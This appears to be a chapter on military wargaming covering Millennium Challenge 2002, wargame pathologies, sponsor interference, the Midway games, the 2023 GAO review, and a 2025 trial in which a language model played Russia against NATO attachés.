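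A staff can estimate how much it would gain by playing again with new Red teams. A statistical rule named after I. J. Good and Alan Turing estimates how much remains unseen. If ten Red teams each make one opening move, and four of those moves occur only once, there is roughly a 40% chance that the eleventh team will open with something new. When nearly every move has turned up several times, the staff can stop recruiting teams of that kind. The estimate covers only people like those who have already played. The real enemy may not be like them, and more games with the same sort of player will not reveal what he would do.

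### Red played by a language model

Good human adversaries are scarce and expensive, so a language model is an attractive substitute. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) reports a trial by the National Security Institute at George Mason University. In November 2025, fifteen defence attachés and senior military representatives from twelve NATO countries played against ChatGPT 4.0, an old model by then, which took the role of Russia. The simulated crisis began when a Russian drilling platform with a naval escort anchored in Norway's economic zone near Svalbard.

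The game had five turns of about a day each, according to the report's appendix, although the main text gives 24 hours for the whole game. If the NATO players did not reach a majority decision within thirty minutes, the alliance did nothing that turn. The model received the same scenario and produced one national decision per turn. Its prompt weighted Russian institutions, with Putin's regime weighted most heavily, and penalized escalation based on the risks of NATO retaliation, Chinese disapproval and unrest at home. A gamemaster checked the output for obvious errors but did not rewrite it.

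When Norway tried to board the platform, the model responded with armed coastguard vessels, a protest at the United Nations, a ban on Arctic crude exports, staged media footage and deniable underwater operations. This split the NATO players between those who wanted to press on and those who feared losing the public argument. The attachés and four outside specialists on Russia, who gave qualitative assessments rather than scores, judged the mixture of pressure and deniability realistic and the play consistent from turn to turn.

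They also found this Russia too sensible. It made no nuclear threats, never lashed out, and raised the pressure by similar steps whatever NATO did. Wolfe attributes this partly to the escalation penalty, which rewarded caution, and partly to such models tending to produce consensus-style answers. The prompt gave Russia no clear goal, and at one point the model proposed a UN conference on the Arctic environment with no visible purpose. It also directed nonexistent gas exports to Poland and based a "safety zone" on a maritime convention. The Latvian attaché noticed that the convention does not provide for such a zone.

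Staff officers play Red badly partly because they have careers to protect and are attached to Blue's plan. A language model has neither motive, but the prompt can reintroduce mirror-imaging because whoever writes it decides what the enemy cares about. In this case, the prompt described Russia as a set of weighted institutions, and the simulated Russia behaved like a rational bureaucracy. It also faced no friction. Every package arrived complete and coordinated, without the supply bottlenecks, corruption or false reporting that the specialists expected of real Russian operations.

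The report concludes that the model forced the kind of hard choices that a human Red would have produced, but no human Red played the same crisis, so the trial cannot show which would have done better. Wolfe acknowledges that the accuracy of an AI adversary's behaviour is inherently difficult to validate. Also in November 2025, the alliance's training centre in Norway held its first AI-enabled wargame experiment. NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *From Strategy to Code* (2025) describes it as a test of whether people and AI can work together in a game, which is a different question from whether a model or a human plays Red better. A suitable comparison would need games like the Arctic ones that Small Wars Journal (2026) reports from Oxford Brookes University in June, which had red teams and a white cell. A model would play Red in half of the games, and the judges would not know which half.

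A model can play the same crisis a hundred times overnight, but this may not solve Schelling's problem, because repeated runs of one prompt resemble the ten officers from the same staff college more than ten outsiders. A staff would probably get more new moves from ten prompts written by ten Russia specialists who disagree with each other, and it could check this with the Good–Turing rule.

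## Millennium Challenge 2002

In the summer of 2002 the American military ran Millennium Challenge 2002, which combined a wargame with a live exercise. Red, the opposing force, won the first battle. Within days the control cell had taken over Red's forces and begun to script their defeat. Few wargames have been documented so fully by both sides.

Paul Van Riper, the retired Marine general who commanded Red, dated his report 12 August, three days before the exercise ended. According to the National Security Archive (2024), it stayed secret until 2024, when the Pentagon released part of it in response to a researcher's 2013 request, after five agencies had reviewed it. The Archive's copy of the report, *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), includes messages that the control cell sent to Red's staff. The organisers gave their side at a press briefing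 on 17 September, *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002), and in a 752-page final report.

### What the command wanted to test

Congress had told U.S. Joint Forces Command, which developed ways for the services to fight together, to run a large experiment with both live and simulated forces. The experiment took two years to prepare and cost $250 million. About 13,500 people took part, at nine sites with live troops and 17 that ran simulations. In the scenario, set in 2007, a rogue general held the south of a Middle Eastern country and had chemical and biological weapons. Lieutenant General B. B. Bell led a Blue team of 350 people against Van Riper's team of 90.

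The command called the idea under test "rapid decisive operations". *Millennium Challenge 2002* (Myers, 2002) describes its three parts. A permanent headquarters of 50 to 60 specialists would be ready before a crisis began. It would work from an operational net assessment, a shared body of intelligence meant to predict how the enemy would react to anything Blue might do. It would then choose actions for their effect on the enemy's will and ability to resist, instead of trying to destroy as much as possible. The command called this approach effects-based operations. It hypothesized that a force of 2007 that used all three could defeat a determined enemy quickly.

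The command's analysis plan, quoted in Van Riper's report, defined success as "validation, refinement, modification, and/or revision" of the concept and did not mention rejecting it.

Van Riper had reason to be wary. In May 2001 he had commanded Red in an earlier experiment, Unified Vision. In *Millennium Challenge*, which is based on interviews with most of the senior officials, Zenko (2015) reports that the control cell told him Blue had destroyed all 21 of his deeply buried ballistic missiles. Blue's commander had never known where they were, but the umpires assumed that future American sensors would find them. The command then told Congress that the experiment had supported effects-based operations. When Van Riper objected, he was promised free play the next year. On the eve of Millennium Challenge, General William Kernan, the head of the command, said that Red "has the ability to win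 here".

The two sides' equipment was uneven from the start. Red's staff had to supply detailed evidence for every weapon they wanted, and got only what such a country might plausibly own in 2007. Blue had equipment that the Pentagon did not expect to field until well after that, including an airborne laser. Blue's ships also fired 117 ballistic missile interceptors, which by Van Riper's reckoning was 67 more than the Navy would have owned even if the first 50 had arrived a year early. He wrote that nobody should draw any conclusion from Blue's success against his missiles.

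### Red strikes first

The control cell let Blue's ships enter the Gulf unopposed before play began. Van Riper had wanted to lay mines and fire on the ships from merchant vessels, but the cell refused because Blue could not adjust its plan during that period.

On 23 July Blue threatened in a diplomatic note to use "all necessary means". In a second document it made eight demands, the last of which, Zenko writes, was surrender, and set a deadline of 10 a.m. Washington time on 27 July. Van Riper expected Blue to attack at the deadline. The real American government had recently announced a policy of preemptive strikes, and Blue had ignored his two offers to talk. On 26 July he rehearsed an air attack with about two-thirds of the aircraft he meant to use, keeping them over land. Blue did not react. Early the next morning a second group of amphibious ships came through the straits, and he decided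 to strike.

His way of giving orders helped to hide the attack. He expected Blue to intercept Red's telephone and radio messages, so couriers carried the most sensitive ones and control towers cleared aircraft for take-off with flashing lights. He told his officers what he wanted done and let them decide how, relying on people who had worked together for years. He called this being "in command and out of control". Some of the control cell's staff had assumed that once Blue destroyed Red's communications centres, Red would switch to mobile and satellite phones, which Blue could intercept. They gave up this assumption only after detailed briefings.

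In Zenko's account, missiles came at the fleet from launchers on land, from commercial ships and from low-flying aircraft, while speedboats packed with explosives attacked at the same time. Van Riper remembered that it was over in five or ten minutes. The accounts differ on the damage:

| Account | Blue's losses |
|---|---|
| Zenko | 19 ships sunk, including the aircraft carrier, several cruisers and five amphibious ships |
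| A retired naval officer's assessment, in Van Riper's report | Major warships and four amphibious ships, less one cruiser after a later correction |
| The control cell's ruling, in the same report | Four ships destroyed, none of them a major warship or an amphibious ship |

Van Riper writes that the control cell worked backwards to its figure from the "minimal ships needed" for Blue to carry on, rather than working out what the missiles would have hit. This is probably the same decision that Zenko describes as refloating the fleet. Kernan told Zenko that he had little choice, because real troops at Fort Bragg, at Fort Irwin and off San Diego were waiting to carry out a landing.

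### How realistic was the attack?

Kernan gave two reasons to distrust the result. First, real amphibious ships were taking part, and commercial traffic confined them to fixed lanes near the coast. The software moved the whole simulated fleet to where those ships were, which put it in view of the shore, although the Navy would normally have fought from over the horizon. Second, the ships' self-defence software, written for the open sea, began to shoot at airliners and merchant vessels in the simulation, and technicians switched it off.

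Van Riper's report describes a narrower fault, in which unnoticed limits in the linked simulations kept Blue from shooting down missiles launched from aircraft. Once this was discovered, the retired naval officer, who had 30 years' experience of surface warfare, recounted Blue's losses without the hits from those missiles. This reduced the count by one ship, the cruiser *Antietam*.

The recount rules out the air-launched missiles as an explanation, but it does not resolve Kernan's objections. It kept the ships in the same positions and did not restore any defences that technicians had switched off against other missiles. The strike is therefore poor evidence of how many ships the United States would have lost in a real Gulf war. Other critics have claimed that Red's motorcycle couriers arrived instantly and that small boats fired missiles longer than the boats themselves. Neither Kernan nor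 Major General Dean Cash, who ran the command's concept development, raised either point at the briefing.

Blue's failure to foresee the opening attack did not depend on where the software put the ships. A Blue intelligence summary of 15 July had noted that Red seemed to be training to hit a valuable ship with many weapons at once. Cash, who could see both sides' plans, watched Blue's staff miss the attack. Bell had sensed that something was coming, apparently from talking to other commanders, but his staff had received no warning from the operational net assessment, one of the main concepts under test. Cash, whose office had developed the concept, said that "obviously, it failed".

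### The control cell takes over Red

From the beginning, Control had barred Red from starting any significant attack between 9 p.m. and 9 a.m., because there were too few staff to run the simulation around the clock. Control rewrote the rules on 28 July and again on the 29th. In the final version for land forces, Red would not initiate combat "but Blue may", though Zenko describes a truce that bound both sides. Van Riper thought the rewriting itself did little harm. He was more concerned that Red could not keep up the pressure overnight.

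A bigger change also came on 29 July, when the landing was close and Red's air defences still threatened the route. The exercise director began sending orders to Red's chief of staff, bypassing Van Riper. One message listed the anti-aircraft batteries that were to have their radars on, which would let Blue find them. The batteries were to "absorb expected BLUE strikes to set conditions", and if that did not work, control would turn off any that survived. A second message described staff "aligning numbers on the objectives" so that Blue would meet the right number of defenders. Zenko adds that control forbade Red to fire on the aircraft bringing in Blue's troops.

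Blue's air commander, Lieutenant General William Hobbins, drew a different lesson. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Expeditionary Test*, he credits stealth aircraft with being able to "kick down the door" of Red's air defences. They may deserve some credit, since Blue had already destroyed several batteries. But he could not tell how much from this exercise, because control told the defenders to show themselves.

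Van Riper also announced on 29 July that he would use sarin, a nerve agent, if Blue invaded the mainland. The director refused to allow it because it did not fit the character written for Red's general. Red's chief of staff asked again on 1 August and was told that Blue's response would involve information too highly classified for the exercise. Two days later, Blue's senior adviser took over deciding where Red's chemical weapons were.

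Control then scripted events beyond the landing. On 5 August Blue was planning to take four islands but could not assemble enough force to attack them all, so control had Red write a surrender for two of them. Blue was also hunting Red's general but could not find him with its own sensors, so control supplied his location every day from 5 August until 9 August, when a Blue raid killed him as scheduled.

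These interventions could create false evidence for the concepts. On 1 August Bell described a planned special forces raid as a sign that the operational net assessment could allow a small force to replace a large one. According to Van Riper, the information behind the raid had come directly from special forces staff in the control cell, and people later worked backwards to connect it to the assessment's database. Van Riper admitted that his own view of Blue was limited. He complained that Blue had barely tried to influence Red through leaflets and broadcasts, but learned after play ended that Blue had made many attempts that nobody had passed on.

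### The organisers' case

Kernan defended the restrictions on Red mainly by citing the schedule. The transport aircraft were available for only 36 hours, and the services needed troops and equipment for real operations after the attacks of September 2001. If an enemy had contaminated a landing zone, a real commander would have waited or landed somewhere else. The exercise had neither the time nor the training areas for that, so Red could not use the chemicals.

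General Peter Pace, vice-chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, defended refloating the fleet. *How MC 02 played out from USJFCOM's perspective* (2006) quotes him as saying that a commander killed on the first day could either sit idle for the next 13 days or come back to life and provide 13 more days of experiment. He was right, because umpires lose nothing by resetting a game if they record the first result and leave Red free to try something else. However, Anderson and Dilegge (2015) write in *Six Rules for Wargaming* that control restored the fleet several times, and each time took capabilities away from Red until Blue could hold its own. Anderson had been on the Red team. They add that control promised to include the earlier results in the analysis but did not.

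The 36-hour window is a good reason to protect the landing from chemicals and anti-aircraft fire. It is a much weaker reason for the island surrenders, which control ordered to help Blue's planners focus. Cash's explanation for the ban on chemical weapons is weaker still. Cash said that Van Riper was playing the general out of character, but Van Riper says he used the character that Cash's own directorate had developed, which included a willingness to use chemical weapons if Blue invaded.

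Kernan and Van Riper also disagreed about Red's purpose. Kernan said he regretted using the words "free play" and that Van Riper had treated an experiment as an exercise. Cash compared Red's commander to the head of the opposing force at the National Training Center, who also cannot act as he likes. But a red cell has a different job, and the command had promised Van Riper that he could win. The command could have separated the exercise from the experiment by scripting the landing for the live troops and letting the war continue freely in the simulation. Kernan told reporters he would prefer to test most such concepts in simulation, where staff can stop, reset and try again.

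Senior officers denied that anyone had fixed the result. Vice Admiral Martin Mayer, Kernan's deputy, rejected the notion that "the books were cooked", and Pace said he absolutely believed that the game "was not rigged". Zenko contrasts these denials with a passage from U.S. Joint Forces Command's own *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report*, according to which Red's free play "was eventually constrained to the point where the end state was scripted", and this scripting ensured a Blue victory. The report's opening summary, however, describes "the most extensive and realistic assessment of our concepts to date".

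The organisers seem to have started with a game that Red could win, then removed Red's choices one after another when they found that a Red victory threatened the landing. The word "eventually" in the admission fits Van Riper's own account, in which the result was fixed by 31 July at the latest. The admission does not show that the command had settled the outcome before play began.

### Corrections to the popular story

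In the version most people know, a maverick general sinks the fleet with speedboats, the Pentagon cheats, and the general resigns in protest. Malcolm Gladwell's book *Blink* (2005) helped make it famous. The argument continues. Wargaming Weekly's *Is this the most controversial wargamer ever?* lists articles up to March 2026, the last of which links the game to that year's war with Iran.

Zenko points out that this story comes mostly from Van Riper, who already thought the concepts were dangerous and set out to win in order to expose them. The command and the Pentagon, by contrast, wanted to confirm them. Zenko also argues that some constraints were inevitable once Congress had demanded that the exercise combine live forces and simulation.

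The speedboats were less important than the popular account suggests. Task & Purpose's *The lost lesson of Millennium Challenge 2002* says they destroyed 19 ships and caused 20,000 casualties. Van Riper's own report lists small boats among the assets that "had minimal effects", although rulings by the exercise controllers may have limited their effect. A reporter at the September briefing said Van Riper had attributed most of the naval losses to cruise missiles.

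Van Riper's resignation is also less dramatic in fuller accounts than in the reports, repeated in the U.S. Naval Institute's *World Naval Developments* (2002), that he had withdrawn in protest. Before he resigned, exercise control had given his chief of staff the power to direct Red's forces. Zenko writes that Van Riper told his team to follow the chief of staff, stepped down after six days, and stayed as an adviser for the remaining 17 days.

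The organisers acknowledged that some concepts were not ready, although critics often suggest they claimed that everything had worked. The trade magazine SIGNAL reported that the exercise had "tested and validated" the new concepts, and Zenko writes that officials said the same of all 11 major concepts. But at the September briefing, Kernan said that only two of the four main concepts were ready to go forward, and that effects-based operations and the operational net assessment needed more work. Myers, writing for the command's side, accepted that American forces could not yet conduct rapid decisive operations on the scale the command wanted.

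Bell believed he had learned from the defeat. He told Zenko that Red had "sunk my damn navy" and that Van Riper had done exactly what he was supposed to do. Bell later became a four-star general and estimated that he had set up at least 20 red teams in his commands in Europe and Korea. This is good evidence that one commander changed his habits, but not that the Pentagon did. Zenko thinks Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld and other senior officials were unable or unwilling to hear the bad news.

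### Six rules

Anderson and Dilegge, two retired Marine officers who later taught wargaming with this case, drew six rules from it. They say the command broke all six.

| Rule | What happened in Millennium Challenge |
|---|---|
| Do not mix a seminar wargame, an experiment and a live exercise | The schedule for live troops decided what Red could do |
| Do not let the people whose concept is on trial run the game | The command's concept staff oversaw Blue, Red and the control cell |
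| Do not let them run the analysis | No independent analysis came out |
| Do not claim that one wargame has validated anything | The command's deputy commander said that it had validated the concepts |
| Make a major wargame part of a programme lasting at least a year | The command held earlier events but ignored a rehearsal with Van Riper as Red |
| Beware of contractors who work for the concept's developers, and of people who attach pet projects | The command had more contractors than military and civilian staff for most of its history |

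The charge is too harsh on the fifth rule. Myers counts 23 workshops and 16 smaller experiments before the main event, so the programme was long enough. The problem was that a warning from a rehearsal could not stop the event, because Congress had mandated it and thousands of troops were already scheduled to take part.

The second and third rules would probably have made the most difference. An independent control cell might still have refloated the ships, because the troops would still have been waiting. But it would have had less reason to script a surrender when Blue could not take the islands, and independent analysts could have reported that failure as a finding.

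The fourth rule also applies to Red's victory. One attack on a fleet in the wrong place cannot establish that Red's missiles would sink a carrier group. The command could have tested this by rerunning the attack in simulation with the fleet over the horizon, its defences working, and Van Riper free to change his plan.

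## How wargames go wrong

Many wargames fail for more ordinary reasons than Millennium Challenge did, such as an outdated line of code or a bored player. Around 2003 Robert Rubel, who directed research and analysis in the US Naval War College's wargaming department, wrote an essay on the ways he had seen organisations misuse wargames. His colleagues added more examples, then decided that a collection of remembered failures needed a theory. *Wargame Pathologies* (Weuve, Perla and colleagues, 2004) therefore starts from Perla's list of the parts of a game and examines how each part can fail. It widens "players" to include controllers and observers, and adds infrastructure, culture and audience.

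A wargame is called healthy if it meets its objectives and unhealthy if it does not. A wargame pathology is the reason a game is unhealthy, provided that it could realistically have met its objectives. If a sponsor wants a wargame to tell him exactly how many missiles to buy, its failure to do so does not indicate a pathology, because no wargame can do that.

The failures in this table come from the study, which lists questions for designers to ask at each step. Some of the signs and remedies are inferences from those questions.

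| Element | A typical failure | How it arises | How someone would notice | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objectives | Only one result is possible | The sponsor wants support for a choice he has already made | The game breaks down when Red plays to win | Agree beforehand what result would count against the plan |
| Scenario | Players win the battle but start a world war | The political limits seem too obvious to write down | Nobody mentions the world war in the review | Put the limits in the players' mission |
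| Database | Players do not trust the figures | The figures come without sources | Players use their own figures | Show the sources and the range of likely results |
| Models | Results are wrong on the very point at issue | Designers reuse a rough model from a game about something else | Experienced players keep disputing the same kind of result | Check each model's assumptions against the new objectives |
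| Rules | A player wins through a quirk | Designers simplify to save time | One odd tactic works every time | Ask someone to try to break the rules before the game |
| Infrastructure | Messages travel too reliably | A network in one building stands in for a worldwide one | No order ever arrives late | Add delays, or draw no conclusions about communications |
| Participants | The "president" worries about a single ship | A junior officer plays far above his experience | Big decisions go by default | Recruit someone closer to the role, or give him a president's options |
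| Analysis | The report announces that the game validated the concept | Nobody recorded why players and umpires decided as they did | The report has opinions but no chain of events | Plan the data collection early and question players at once |
| Culture | Players avoid moves that would embarrass their service | The service takes special pride in one mission | Nobody questions that mission | Add outsiders and report the bias |
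| Audience | Players become cautious | They know who will read the report | They speak more freely during breaks | Promise not to attribute remarks |

One naval officer exploited a quirk in NAVTAG, a computer game the Navy used for training. The game normally ran in two-minute turns but switched to 30-second turns when missiles were on their way. He kept his radars off until the shorter turns alerted him to the missiles, then turned them on and shot at the missiles.

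### Hand waves and old code

Rubel's essay, which the study reprints, begins with events that are not wargames. Wargamers call them BOGSATs, for "bunch of guys sitting around a table". Rubel identified them by checking whether the report describes what happened, such as plans and battles, or only what people said. Some BOGSATs occur because nobody defined the objectives well enough to design a game. In others, a sponsor who wants to control the result has his staff do the planning and evaluation beforehand, and hand-picked participants then discuss the outcome. Rubel thought better design would prevent the first kind. He doubted that anything would prevent the second while careers and large budgets were at stake, and suggested that the Pentagon or Congress appoint a wargaming inspector general.

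Real games can fail when an umpire allows something without checking whether it is possible, which Rubel calls a hand wave. At the river, an umpire would be hand-waving if he let Blue have its bridge at 8.30 just because engineers can build bridges. Rubel's example is a Marine brigade that meets its stored equipment at sea, which nobody had shown it could do. A hand wave may be reasonable in a game about future forces, so he asks only that umpires write down each major assumption so analysts can tell which results depend on it.

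Assumptions are harder to find in software than in loss tables like Reisswitz's, which Prussian officers could read and correct. In a game for students from several war colleges, Rubel's staff used a RAND computer simulation to decide the results, and Blue's air commanders kept complaining about them. After a long search, the staff found that the program gave Blue's tactical aircraft only 25% effectiveness at night, a figure the commanders could not see. A programmer had written it before infrared imaging and night-vision goggles came into use, and it had remained through years of updates to the rest of the program.

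Umpires can also give players too little information. They might tell Blue's commander what percentage of his force he has lost and where his units now are, but not why the attack failed. If he asks, they tell him to stay out of tactical details. Rubel does not accept that this simulates the fog of war, because the information is missing only for lack of time or preparation. In one large game, a symbol on the commanders' shared electronic map could stand for several Red units, but nobody had told the players this. When Blue destroyed some of those units, the overworked umpires reported it by text chat but did not update the map. The commanders stopped trusting the map. An analyst who did not know the cause could have wrongly concluded that commanders distrust shared maps in general.

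Wargames can also go wrong because they have a fixed length, such as three days or two weeks, set by when the players must return to their other jobs. When a game runs late, the director usually skips ahead to the phase that the sponsor cares about. The umpires must then invent the decisions that players would have made in between, and the next phase starts from those invented decisions. Rubel writes that "garbage on schedule is still garbage," and would rather let some games end early and schedule another to carry on from there.

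### The three witches

A director may know all this and still run a bad game, because people who outrank him can change it. Downes-Martin (2014), in *Your Boss, Players, and Sponsor*, identifies these people as the director's own superiors, the senior players and the sponsor. He calls them the three witches, after those whose advice leads Macbeth to ruin.

He has watched each of the first two spoil a game. In one, a senior leader above the director joined with the sponsor's staff officer to change the design halfway through, over the director's objections. The analysts could no longer compare data from before and after the change, and they lost information the sponsor needed. In another, a retired three-star officer leading a team of players redesigned the game during play. The sponsor, a serving four-star officer, got worse results because the director did not stand up to the retired officer.

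Sponsors cause trouble when they arrive with an answer they want to promote, and when they stay away. One sponsor's staff told Downes-Martin their chief's top priority and saw no need for him to meet the chief. He insisted, and at the meeting the sponsor flatly contradicted the staff.

He thinks senior people interfere partly because their skills have lapsed after years of managing and past success has made them overconfident. They may also have a stake in the result. He borrows three risk factors that the physicist David Goodstein found in nearly all cases of scientific fraud. The culprits thought they already knew the answer, were under career pressure, and worked in fields where nobody expects to reproduce an experiment exactly. A wargame's sponsor can easily meet all three conditions.

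Directors give way when a general wants to change a game because there is no time during play to explain why the change would ruin the data, and because the general may control the director's career or budget. Officers also change jobs every year or two, so a weak director can gamble that he or the sponsor will have moved on before anyone discovers that the results are worthless.

Downes-Martin's main remedy is for the game director to interview the sponsor in person for about an hour before any design work. The director asks what the sponsor wants, why he wants it, why he does not have it already, and when he is leaving his post. For a game about landing a brigade from ships instead of foreign bases, one sponsor said that a base at sea was easier to protect. When asked why, he said it was easier to disperse, which mattered because he wanted to keep his options flexible. From these answers,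 the designer knows that players must be able to disperse the ships. The director writes up the answers in one to three pages for the sponsor to sign, and recruits senior players only if they accept the design.

If someone still demands a change during play, the director should explain the damage it would do, insist that the report record the change, and then obey if his own superiors order him to. This is weak protection, because it depends on people reading the report. Downes-Martin's evidence is his own experience, told without names, and as a professional he has an interest in giving professionals more authority. Senior players are sometimes right, as the air commanders were about their aircraft at night. A director needs to welcome factual complaints like theirs while resisting a general who wants to redesign the game.

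### The Kaiser's side

Kaiser Wilhelm II was a senior player who was especially hard to resist. He liked to lead one side in the German army's annual manoeuvres, and his officers arranged for him to win. When he offered the younger Moltke the post of chief of the general staff in January 1905, Moltke objected that an enemy who was not free to act gave everyone a false idea of war. He said he would accept only if the Kaiser did not interfere personally in military command.

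The story comes from Moltke's papers, which his widow published after the war. *General von Moltke's Memoirs* (The Spectator, 1923) notes that he had by then become the scapegoat for the defeat on the Marne, so she had reason to show him standing up to the Kaiser. Her edition also credits the Kaiser with holding back until 1914. But *The German Manoeuvres* (Taranaki Herald, 1908), a cable from Berlin, puts the Kaiser in supreme command more than three years after that conversation, first with the Reds and then with the Blues, and reports that his side "always won". The cable is only a few lines long and doesn't describe the umpires' rulings, and a commander with an even chance in each of two battles would win both one time in four. Still, it is hard to believe that the Kaiser had given up taking part.

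### The dice before Midway

In the best-known case of a corrupted wargame, a Japanese admiral returned sunken aircraft carriers to play. The Japanese navy planned to capture Midway, an American-held atoll in the Pacific, in June 1942. The Naval War College Museum's *You Sank My Aircraft Carrier!* (2021) describes the games the navy held from 1 to 4 May aboard the battleship *Yamato*. Rear Admiral Ugaki Matome ran them and was chief umpire, although he was chief of staff to Admiral Yamamoto, the plan's main backer.

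The player commanding the American side sent bombers from Midway against the Japanese carriers. An umpire rolled dice and got nine hits, enough to sink the *Akagi* and the *Kaga*. Ugaki reduced the nine hits to three, which kept the *Akagi* afloat. The *Kaga* stayed sunk in that game but returned in a later one about New Caledonia and Fiji. A month later, American aircraft destroyed both ships and a third carrier on the first day of the real battle. Jonathan Parshall and Anthony Tully, in their history of Midway, call the games "four days of scripted silliness".

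Rob Doane, the museum's curator, cautions against faulting Ugaki for doubting the nine hits. The bombers in the game flew from land, and in the real battle, B-17 bombers from Midway dropped dozens of bombs on the carriers from high altitude without hitting a single ship. Dive-bombers sank the carriers. Ugaki was therefore right to think nine hits was too many, and even three was too high for land-based bombers.

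The evidence for the story is also poor. No records of the games survive, and the only witness to describe Ugaki's ruling is Fuchida Mitsuo, who commanded the *Akagi*'s air group. He published his account in 1951, for Japanese readers who were angry with their wartime leaders. Historians have since found that several of his claims were wrong. He said, for example, that the Japanese aircraft were minutes from taking off when the dive-bombers arrived, but records show that they were still in their hangars. He also falsely claimed to have attended the surrender aboard the USS *Missouri*.

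Doane concludes that Ugaki's decision was sound even if Fuchida told the truth. That is fair if the decision is judged only as a ruling on high-altitude bombing. But the dice roll also gave the planners reason to ask what the fleet would do if the Americans struck first and sank two carriers by any means. Ugaki could have corrected the number of hits and then played that situation separately. Bringing back the *Kaga* for the attack on New Caledonia and Fiji is harder to defend. Refloating Blue's fleet in 2002 at least let the experiment continue, but this attack was to follow Midway, so the planners needed to know whether they could carry it out with fewer carriers.

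### What one victory is worth

Suppose that nobody interferes and Blue wins. The result is still weak evidence for the plan. Imagine a staff that thinks its plan is equally likely to be good or poor, where a good plan would win the game 80% of the time and a poor one 40%. After one win, the chance that the plan is good is

0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.4) ≈ 67%

Suppose half of all plans are good, and that good plans win 80% of honest wargames while poor plans win 40%. A win then raises the chance that a plan is good from 50% to 67%, so a staff that called the winning plan good would still be wrong one time in three. If the sponsor pressures the umpires until poor plans also win 80% of the time, the chance after a win is 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.8), or 50%, the same as before the game. Choosing which games to report does similar damage, because a poor plan has a 78% chance of winning at least one of three honest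 games, and the sponsor can cite that one.

These calculations also assume that the game's models are right. Weuve and Perla's group compares good analysis of a wargame to studying history, where the aim is to learn why people made their decisions and what followed. They think a game raises issues for further study but cannot validate a concept. A single game can still expose a fault, such as the missing bridge.

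Officials across the US Defense Department advised against using a single wargame to justify a major decision, according to *Defense Analysis* (2023) by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress. They recommended playing games in series, alongside exercises and computer modelling. Even people at the same game may disagree about what it showed, as Becca Wasser, who ran a think tank's gaming laboratory, points out in Gordon's *Pentagon Needs to Do Better Job of Tracking Wargames, Report Finds*.

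A wargame can meet its objectives and still mislead people. The 2004 study accepts that winning support for a doctrine may be a realistic objective if the audience respects games and has not made up its mind. By the study's definition, such a game is healthy if it persuades the audience, even if the doctrine is bad. The study acknowledges that a healthy game can have "noxious side effects" and asks designers and sponsors to watch for them. *Plans, Pedagogy and Paper Wars*, which compares German, British and Russian army games from before 1914, also treats communicating a plan and generating information about it as separate purposes. The danger is that a reader will mistake a game that communicated a plan for one that tested it. A report can prevent this by stating whether Red could have won and what the sponsor would have done if Red had.

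### The 2023 review

In 2015 Robert Work, then the deputy defense secretary, began an effort to revive wargaming in the Pentagon. It introduced a $10 million annual fund and a repository for information about games. Five years later, according to War on the Rocks' *When the World's at Stake*, interest was still rising but nobody knew whether the department's wargames were working.

The GAO review drew on more than 50 organisations, mainly through interviews and documents. Its auditors did not check whether past games had reached the right answers, so they could not settle that question either. But they did find conditions in which the failures described above are likely to go unnoticed.

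Many wargame sponsors depend on people with something to sell. The Naval War College's wargamers are outside their sponsors' chain of command and told auditors they could resist pressure, but they could meet only about 40% of the demand for their games. Eight of the eleven combatant commands, the headquarters that plan and run American operations, said they lacked the resources for the wargaming they needed. Some of the unmet demand goes to contractors, who have a financial reason to please sponsors. One command suspected that an aerospace company had used a wargame to promote systems it was selling.

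Record-keeping was another weakness. Most organisations did not have to put their games in the repository, and several officials had never heard of it. Some results were never recorded. A sponsor could therefore repeat an old mistake without knowing it, and a sceptic could not find out how a concept had performed in earlier games. There were also staffing problems, as no service had standard qualifications for wargamers and officials struggled to find people who could play Red well.

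The auditors made ten recommendations, and the department agreed with all of them. GAO now lists three as complete, all about training. The Navy has set qualifications for the people who direct, develop and analyse games, and has an agreement that secures intelligence support, which matters most for playing Red. Its war college also started a two-week introductory course in 2026. The Air Force and the Space Force have set education requirements. The Army plans to create a formal wargaming qualification and a red-cell course, but both depend on extra money.

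The other seven recommendations remain open. They include a study of the risks of relying on outside providers and a common system for sharing results. As of December 2025, the department had not reported progress on either to the auditors. Better training should reduce honest mistakes in design, but it will do less to stop sponsors from moving their games to more compliant providers and leaving defeats out of the repository.

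## How well wargames predict

Many wargamers would object to judging a wargame by whether it foretold what happened. "Games do not predict—people do," Peter Perla writes in a paper included in *Validity and Utility of Wargaming* (Downes-Martin, Anderson and colleagues, 2017). A player combines an insight from the game with everything else he knows and makes his own forecast. Rubel (2006), in *The Epistemology of War Gaming*, calls the knowledge that games produce "indicative", meaning that at best it shows what could happen in a war and how one event might lead to another. He thinks that a game run on umpires' judgement can reveal defects in a plan but cannot show who would win, partly because umpires sometimes decide what the next move requires and choose results to fit.

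Rubel keeps some role for prediction, because knowledge that helps someone choose must include something about what the choice will lead to. But some findings from games require no forecast. In one homeland security game, a state emergency agency learned that it had to request federal help formally after a disaster. Another game showed that no American service had invested enough in suppressing air defences to support an early airborne assault. Both findings concern the players' own side, so anyone who doubts them can look them up. Wargames become famous for their claims about what an enemy will do, which are much harder to check.

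### Counting the misses

Even the modest claim that games reveal dangers and weaknesses needs evidence. The best evidence would be a list of every warning from a set of games, recorded before the events and including those that came to nothing. Researchers could then compare these warnings with those of similar staffs who had spent the same time reading and arguing instead of playing. The Pentagon's repository of games is too patchy to supply such a list.

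People instead have a collection of famous successful predictions. If officials play 200 games about possible wars, and each has a one-in-twenty chance of resembling a later war by luck, about ten will seem to have predicted a war. Writers will cite those ten and forget the other 190.

In one of the forgotten games, described in Brookings' *Lesson from a Future War with Iraq*, former officials, officers and Middle East experts played out an American-led invasion of Iraq. Iraq fired missiles at Israel, tried to create chaos in Jordan and encouraged fighting between Kurds and Turks. None of this featured in the real invasion in 2003. The game was meant to explore how Saddam Hussein might cause trouble, so these differences don't make it a failure. But if he had fired missiles at Israel, people would now be quoting the game as a prediction.

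### Newport and the Pacific

Between the world wars, students at the US Naval War College repeatedly gamed a war against Japan. Chester Nimitz, who studied there in 1922–23 and later commanded the Pacific Fleet, told the college in 1960 that because of these games nothing in the real war had been a surprise, "absolutely nothing except the kamikaze tactics". Sea History (2020) quotes the remark and adds that Nimitz was playing to his audience.

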